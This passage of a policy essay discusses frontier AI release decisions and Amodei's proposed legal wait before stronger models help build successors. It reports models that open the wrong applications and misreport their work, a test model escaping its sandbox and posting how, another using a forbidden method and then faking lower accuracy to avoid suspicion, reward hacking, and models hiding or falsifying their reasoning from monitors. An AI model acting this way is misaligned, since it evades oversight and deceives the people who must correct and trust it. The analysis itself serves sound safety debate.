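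Most of the methods labs developed after GPT-2 do not help with this problem. Identity checks keep out criminals, but a model that exceeds its instructions could harm an honest customer. A filter for hacking or biology requests would not flag a request to tidy a folder. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, whereas these evaluations measured what it tended to do without being asked. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues had already proposed in 2023 that developers test for both.

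OpenAI also did not have to forecast what attackers would want, though it still had to assume that the model would behave towards customers roughly as it had in the tests. A bad test result is more trustworthy than a good one, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual but is unlikely to act more deceptively.

The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI puts safety before revenue than it first appears, because a model that opens the wrong applications and misreports its work is also a poor product. Still, cancelling a major release a few days before the planned month is expensive. OpenAI released a later model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

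Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview. The Decoder describes one that escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), reached the internet and posted details of how it got out. Another used a forbidden method to get an answer, then made its result look less accurate to avoid suspicion. Anthropic judged that the finished model did such things less often than Opus 4.6, but that the consequences could be worse because it was more capable.

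Those incidents happened inside the company, before it had a release to decide on. Anthropic had been worried enough to spend 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. It had never arranged such a review before. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. The review had not reproduced the long tasks on connected systems that worried the company most.

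### Staff who doubt that the next models can be released

By November, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI thought the problem might not be temporary. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed these models could be safely released.

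The sources described two technical problems. First, in reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches to a task and training strengthens the ones that score well, even if they involve cheating. A more capable model finds more ways to cheat. Second, researchers look for bad intentions in the reasoning that many models write before they act, but the most advanced internal models sometimes left out their real reasoning or wrote a misleading version.

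The second problem could make the tests unreliable. If a model can hide why it did something, a lab may be unable to tell whether good behaviour in an evaluation means that the model is safe or that it has learned what the testers want, and more testing of the same kind would not settle the question.

Some employees thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with their help. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit first.

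The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common these views are in companies with thousands of employees. They may have talked to a journalist because they were unusually worried. But the companies did not dispute the main point in their replies. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold back even when that was costly.

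Anthropic's spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good objection to the third possibility. An internal model can still write code that the company runs, reach other systems and help to design its successor. According to Mills, unreleased models caused the security incident at Hugging Face. A lab that never released another model would avoid misuse by customers but still face these dangers. Outsiders would know less about the dangers, and the lab would keep the most powerful tools for itself.

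### Amodei's proposal for a wait

In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a rule for this earlier stage. He wants a law that makes labs wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside labs, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

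The wait would apply even if the lab never intended to sell the model. It would matter most if the developers had missed a fault in the model. Such a model might write flawed training code or give misleading advice about the next model's safety, and its successor might then have the same fault and conceal it better. Testing the successor just before release would be too late to prevent this.

The proposed wait is 60 to 90 times as long as the review that Mythos Preview received. If a 60-day wait had begun on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff started using the model widely, the model could not have helped to build its successor until 25 April, almost three weeks after the public announcement. Staff could still have used it for other work in the meantime. That would probably have revealed more than leaving the model unused, because watching it at work revealed behaviour that the first review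 had missed.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. Anthropic could benefit if compliance was harder for smaller rivals. But the wait would mainly affect the few companies that can build a much stronger model, including Anthropic, so the accusation fits the plan's general requirements for assessment and testing better than it fits the wait.

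Competition is a bigger difficulty. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind, roughly the length of the longer wait. A company that waited alone could continue its research with older models, so it would lose only the progress that the new one would have added. A law would remove this disadvantage among American companies, but not against Chinese developers unless their government agreed to something similar.

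Officials would also have to define "much stronger". Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a striking leap, so it would probably have qualified, while Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking and might not have. A lab could avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into several small ones, much as a series of open-weight releases can add up to a large increase in risk. To prevent that, the law could compare each new model with the last one that had completed a full wait, rather than just the model before it.
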